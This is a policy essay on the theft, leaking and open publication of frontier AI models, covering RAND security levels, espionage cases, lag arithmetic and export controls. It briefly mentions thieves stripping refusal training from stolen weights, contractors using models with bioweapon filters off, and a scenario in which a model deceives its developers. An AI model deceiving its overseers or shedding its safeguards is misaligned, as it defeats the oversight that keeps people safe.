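Besides weights, thieves can steal what researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights give a thief one working model at once, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But an insight is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

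| What the thief takes | What it gains | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One finished model | Until its own models are as good, probably months |
| Training code and data | A way to train a similar model, given enough compute | Until methods and hardware change; good data may last longer |
| Research findings | Better methods for later models | Weeks to years, until it would have found or read them anyway |
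| Chip and data-centre designs | Help in building its own compute | Probably years, but only if it can manufacture the chips |

The range for research findings comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the other periods are rough judgements. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) noted that developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a follower can get some of the same data legally.

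Findings are the hardest of these to protect. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or stop, but a researcher can explain some of the most valuable findings in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A finding that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance saves time in the same way that distillation does. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved that compute about every eight months, so the finding saves about eight months for a follower that can't get more chips. If the follower's compute is also growing fivefold a year, as compute for frontier models has, the finding saves only about three months.

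Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft could save an adversary years of progress, but they did not try to measure the effect of any particular theft. Years seems too much for a follower that is only months behind, but it may be right for a country with good engineers and little experience of training frontier models.

### Why weights differ from a stolen bomb design

Soviet designers had a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for the plutonium. A thief can use stolen model weights as soon as they are loaded onto suitable computers. RAND's 2024 report found that the thief would need only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights might reveal.

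The report estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. At that rate, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train GPT-4. Prices have changed since 2024, but the comparison shows how much of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it.

A small group of hackers or weapons engineers could therefore benefit from stolen weights almost immediately. Giving the model to a whole army or economy would take far more chips, and Chinese companies are already short of them. They have ways around the shortage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites American charges that a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in Southeast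 Asia. But running stolen weights in a rented foreign data centre would carry some risk of discovery.

The thief can also adapt the model, for example by removing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests (Thiergart, 2025). Building a better successor is harder because the weights reveal only some of the methods behind them and don't include the training code, the data or the record of failed experiments. China's engineers had a similar problem with the Soviet R-2 missile, which they could copy from drawings before they could design a longer missile.

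### Known thefts and leaks

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to hire him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models, and that some allegedly contained chip blueprints. The software let thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, according to Information Age.

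In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had taken thousands of pages for China's benefit, and an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing.

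Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the State Department was targeting his business network.

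Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023. Prosecutors said its documents described plans to copy Google's computing platform and improve it for Chinese needs. A new company would have needed a manufacturer able to make Google's chips, or would have had to adapt the software to other chips. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling. The case is good evidence that an employee could take such files and of what Ding hoped to do with them, but it doesn't show that they helped anyone catch up faster.

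Another American case involved military sensors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The technology he stole helps detect missile launches and lets fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, almost four times the length of Ding's sentence.

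Frontier weights have leaked, though no one has shown that they leaked to a spy service. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Anthropic has also accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Competitors could learn from that code how the tool directs the model, but could not use it to run Claude on their own computers.

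People can also use a closed model without permission and without obtaining its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors did this with several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Their access lasted several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had taken the weights, they could have kept using the models after Anthropic closed their access.

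The lack of a documented state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice a careful thief, or may have reasons not to announce the loss. The public did not learn about the atomic spy Theodore Hall until 1995, half a century after he passed on American secrets.

### How well laboratories can protect weights from states

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, which companies and outside experts still use to compare protection.

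| Level | Whom it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and employees who turn against the company |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about how to defend against states. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

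In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. She called this her own estimate because companies don't publish their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop attacks by states. It mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

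The companies' policies are consistent with these estimates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies deal with protecting weights, but a policy can describe a goal that the company has not reached. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard at first explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a state. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends more security for the industry and mentions RAND's SL4, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi.

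In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed a first version of a standard for SL5, the highest security level. Thiergart had said a year earlier that laboratories were not on course to be able to use SL5, and that reaching it would take cooperation between companies and the government. The standard gives companies a target, but its publication doesn't show that any of them has met it. On this evidence, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model's weights from at least some American companies.

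### The lag after a one-time theft

Suppose a follower is 7 months behind, steals the leader's current model and needs 1 month to put it into use. By then the leader has moved on by a month, so the lag is 1 month. If the follower then advances at half the leader's pace, it loses half a month every month, and after 12 months it is 7 months behind again. More generally, the old lag returns after

*t* = (*L* − *d*) / (1 − *s*) months

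where *L* is the lag before the theft, *d* is the time needed to field the stolen model and *s* is the follower's later pace as a share of the leader's. All the numbers here are invented.

| What happens after the theft | Lag when fielded | Follower's pace (*s*) | Months until the lag is 7 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can run the model but not improve it | 1 month | 0 | 6 |
| It advances at half the leader's pace | 1 month | 0.5 | 12 |
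| The model speeds its research by half | 1 month | 0.75 | 24 |
| The model doubles its research speed | 1 month | 1 | Never |
| The stolen model was unreleased and 3 months ahead | 2 months ahead of public models | 0.5 | 18 |

A stolen model's effect on the thief's research matters so much because it changes the pace of that research in every later month. But the leader's researchers have the same model, and may soon have a better one. The thief's pace rises relative to the leader's only if the stolen model helps the thief more than the leader's own models help the leader. Even if the model generates many ideas, the thief's research may remain slow because it lacks the compute to test them.

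The last row measures the lag from the leader's public releases, as most published measurements do. The leader would have released the stolen model 3 months after the theft, and the thief fields it after 1 month, so the thief starts 2 months ahead of public models. If the thief then advances at half the leader's pace, it loses that lead in 4 months and falls 7 months behind after another 14.

AI laboratories hold some models that they have not released. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The difference can't be converted into months of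 lead, but it suggests that a thief who wanted help with research would do better to steal the unreleased model.

If the follower's own programme would have stayed 7 months behind, the theft saves 6 months at first but nothing after a year, because by then the models it would have built without the theft would be as good as anything it had built from the stolen one. If the follower would have advanced at half the leader's pace without the theft, it would have been 13.5 months behind by the time the table shows it back at 7, so the theft saves a lasting 6.5 months.

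Chinese laboratories have recently stayed within months of the frontier, so a single theft would probably help them only temporarily unless it also sped up their research. It could still matter a lot if they used the stolen model in a war or a large hacking campaign during those months. A thief could also become worse off if it neglected its own work, as East German industry seems to have done while the Stasi supplied it with Western technology.

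RAND expects the highest levels of security for model weights to slow research by restricting who can see what. If these restrictions slowed a leader by 10 percent, its lead would shrink by 1.2 months over a year. The theft in the example shortens the lead by 6 months at once, so the restrictions would be worthwhile on this measure only if they reduced the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. The threshold would be higher if the thief's gain soon faded, and lower if the stolen model sped up the thief's research.

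### Scenarios that depend on theft or a short lead

The best-known scenario of weight theft is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the story, Chinese spies steal the best model of a fictional American company in early 2027. They could have stolen an earlier model, but they had reason to wait for a better one because a theft might lead the company to improve its security. The stolen model speeds up Chinese research, though China has less compute. Later that year China is about two months behind, and American leaders hesitate to slow down even when they find signs that their newest model is deceiving them.

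The scenario assumes the theft, so it is not evidence that such a theft will happen or of how much time it would save. Later updates have changed the forecast dates for powerful AI more than once. The update of November 2026 says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, a stolen model could soon speed up a thief's research much more than today's models can. But faster research would also make any delay set the thief back further. If the leader's research ran three times as fast as now and a thief took a month to field the model, the leader would make three months of progress at today's pace in that time.

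Thiergart thinks that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a leader that lost days, weeks or months to sabotage might never recover its position. That could happen if each advance sped up the next by enough, but she admits that nobody knows how long the setback would have to be.

Anthropic's *2028* describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods, which widens its lead. This is plausible, and it suggests that a thief short of chips would fall behind again. But Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. It also expects a government to field new AI capabilities in weeks, whereas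 the history of earlier weapons suggests that armed forces often take years to change how they work.

Stealing weights would matter more as the lead grew, a possibility the paper does not consider. If the lead were 18 months, a thief that fielded the stolen model in 1 month would cut its lag by 17 months, compared with 6 months in the earlier example. If the thief then advanced at half the leader's pace, it would take almost three years to fall 18 months behind again. So if chip controls worked as well as Anthropic hopes, China would have more reason to steal a model, and the United States would have more to lose from poor security.

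## Open publication: how fast AI research and models are reproduced

A follower does not need to steal what the leader publishes. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. It also published R1's weights, so followers that could not have reproduced DeepSeek's work could download the finished model.

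### What each kind of publication saves

A leader can publish a result, which shows that something is possible. It can also publish the method, usually in a paper, or the finished artefact, which for a language model means the weights.

| What the leader publishes | Work the follower can skip | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Finding out whether the goal is possible | Finding a method, then all the training |
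| The method | Much of the search for a method | Collecting data, getting the method to work, training |
| The weights | Training | Running the model, adapting it, putting it to use |

Epoch AI compares an AI breakthrough to the first four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has succeeded, the others know they can do it too and put more effort into it.

Followers still have to run some experiments even when a method has been published. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they can't simply copy what others have learned. Some of those experiments presumably test the companies' own ideas.

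Nothing in the history of the bomb corresponds to publishing a model's weights, which gives others the finished model. The Smyth Report outlined how to make plutonium, but its readers still had to produce it themselves.

### How long reproduction has taken

| Original | What the leader had disclosed | Follower's version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The method, but not the weights | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months |
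| GPT-3, May 2020 | The same | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | The result and an outline of the design | RoseTTAFold (academics), less accurate | About 7 months |
| o1, September 2024 | The result and the general approach | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test results, then public access to a similar model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index | About 6 months |

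According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had a better model than OpenAI's language model GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper, while Meta took 23 months to complete the first successful deliberate replication. Both companies could read the paper, so the difference must come from other things, such as when they started and how much compute they committed. DeepMind kept its model, Gopher, private until December 2021, so a count from public dates would have put it about 18 months behind OpenAI.

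*Drivers of large language model diffusion* finds that most laboratories that had a model like GPT-3 before May 2022 developed it through their own incremental research. After that, laboratories usually obtained one that another laboratory had replicated and published. Lambert notes that Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B's training along with the model. Such a record can pass on practical experience that a paper leaves out.

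AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a better test of what a follower can do with a result and a few hints. The academics who built RoseTTAFold, a similar program, knew the main parts of AlphaFold 2's design but not its detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published RoseTTAFold. On one accuracy measure from a protein-prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used roughly half as much compute as DeepMind.

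OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had longer to think. It hid most of the model's reasoning and did not publish the details of its training method. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. DeepSeek had already developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and used it to train R1. The 130 days between o1's preview release and R1's release therefore don't show how long a less prepared follower would have needed.

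In 2026 Chinese companies tried to build their own versions of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a similar level of general ability, but it is weaker at hacking because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write attacks.

These cases show no clear link between how much the leader disclosed and how quickly followers caught up. OpenAI revealed far more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet followers caught up with o1 faster. By 2024 more laboratories had the chips and staff to work from limited information, and more of them were trying to catch up.

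AI may also shorten the time it takes to turn a published method into a working copy. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an AI system trained to reproduce single figures from published papers in small-scale tasks that took up to an hour. Its skills carried over to full-scale tasks that needed up to eight hours and eight Nvidia B300 chips. That test had only eight tasks, with one attempt at each, and reproducing a figure is far easier than reproducing a frontier model.

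### American methods and Chinese weights

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper explained how the model worked. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Other leading American laboratories now withhold much of the same information.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that engineers will discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Such talk probably helps nearby American rivals more than Chinese ones.

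Chinese companies moved toward open models after R1. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but one of its directors, Li Zixuan, said R1 had shown that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API anyway. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote these remarks in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* and add a national motive. They write that China is short of compute, and that publishing weights lets developers everywhere improve its models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to them.

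In July 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report and key parts of the infrastructure used to train it, according to Xinhua (2026). But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe, so a follower could run these models but not rebuild them.

The division between the countries isn't strict. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld its best models since mid-2024. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay. Meta later planned to close its next generation of models, but Lambert's October 2026 list of open-weight licences includes a new Meta model, Muse Spark Open.

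### What the leader learns from followers

American laboratories can read Chinese papers and study Chinese weights. DeepSeek has published methods such as GRPO and MLA, the second of which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Researchers in both countries used to run their experiments on Meta's Llama models, and their findings influenced later models. Lambert writes that they now mostly use Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers also move between companies, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from Mistral to OpenAI.

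*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a way to work out what these flows do to the lag. It models a follower's progress as its own research plus *diffusion*, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. With steady speeds, this gives

monthly change in gap = leader's pace − follower's own pace − share closed × gap

The gap stops changing when

gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / share closed

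The lag in months is the gap divided by the leader's pace. Suppose the leader's pace is 1 and the follower's own pace is 0.5. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Situation | Leader's pace | Share of gap closed each month | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge flows freely | 1 | 10% | 5 months |
| The leader keeps more secrets, at no cost to itself | 1 | 5% | 10 months |
| The same secrecy slows the leader by a tenth | 0.9 | 5% | 8.9 months |
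| The same secrecy slows the leader by a third | 0.67 | 5% | 5 months |
| The follower stops publishing, which slows the leader by a tenth | 0.9 | 10% | 4.4 months |

In this example, publishing its own work adds about half a month to the follower's lag, because the leader learns from it. A follower may accept that to gain users and improvements made by outsiders.

The lag settles at a fixed length because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. This may help explain why open models were still only about six months behind in February 2026, by Lambert's estimate, although American laboratories had far more resources. Secrecy also lengthens the lag slowly. If the leader in the second row began keeping more secrets today, the lag would grow from 5 months to only about 7.3 months after a year.

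*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly concludes that followers might catch up much more slowly if leaders kept their innovations to themselves, but would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress was shared.

### An army without its own laboratory

An army that downloads the best open-weight model has about the same model lag as that model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days on a general index when its weights came out, though open models are further behind in hacking. A country that would have needed five years to train such a model saves almost all of that time. China's army saves much less, since it could presumably have obtained a private copy from a Chinese company.

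Cheung and Wang write that Chinese officials want government and military users to hold a model's weights themselves, so that these users can train it further on classified data and keep using it if a supplier cuts them off.

The army still needs hardware. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes half a byte, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and holding them takes at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Smaller models need less hardware but are further behind. Mozilla found that on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models' performance within a year.

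Putting the model to use also takes work. In a survey of software developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tools rather than weaker models. It favours open source, so it had no reason to exaggerate this problem. Armies probably find this work harder than most companies do, because they have stricter security rules and older computer systems.

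A model may supply some of the expertise the army lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, in which the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model. But a good score on such a test doesn't show that a beginner could learn to do the laboratory work from the model.

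An army in this position depends on others continuing to publish. If they stopped, it could keep the models it had, but it would fall another month behind every month.

### Proposals to restrict openness

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology overseas, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, or anything already public through open-source releases or papers. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. From the day of the announcement, companies had to register certain transfers. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1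 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the draft had not ended open releases of leading Chinese models.

Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers file a notice before releasing basic models, undergo a security review before releasing frontier models, and generally not publish the most sensitive models. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, says officials had also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

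The United States has never controlled published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reports that some advocacy groups wanted the controls to cover open models, and that an official said American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule was issued. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect.

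American officials have since considered security warnings and limits on government purchases to discourage the use of Chinese models (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). By mid-October the distillation allegations had not led them to add any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November they were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, such as Airbnb's use of Qwen for customer service (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). None of these measures would stop a foreign army from downloading a model, and they could reduce what American companies learn from Chinese work.

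The best argument for restricting releases is that nobody can undo a release, and a developer cannot see or stop users who remove a published model's safeguards. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have called limits on the release of frontier weights one of the strongest safeguards available. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, because most people lack the compute to run the largest models on a threatening scale. But Z.ai publishes such models, and a small group of hackers may need to run only one copy.

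Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies signed an open letter in July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they argued would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Some signatories profit from open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that bans on open models cannot work, because training a model near the frontier is cheap enough that another country would eventually publish one.

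By Raschka's figures, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If a Chinese ban had kept the country's developers from publishing anything, people who rely on downloads would have been at least 84 days further behind. The difference could have been larger if Amazon had learned from Chinese releases.

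Lambert argues that secrecy also hurts the leader, because the United States is losing influence over the scientific community while Chinese laboratories improve faster by building on one another's published work. The move from Llama to Qwen as the standard model for experiments supports the first claim. But the most secretive American laboratories still have the best models, and Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with many of the field's most important innovations. Secrecy may therefore mainly harm American universities and smaller companies. In the invented example above, secrecy would have to slow the leader by a third to cancel its effect on the lag. Nobody has measured how much it actually slows the leader, but the leading laboratories' continued progress makes a slowdown that large seem unlikely.
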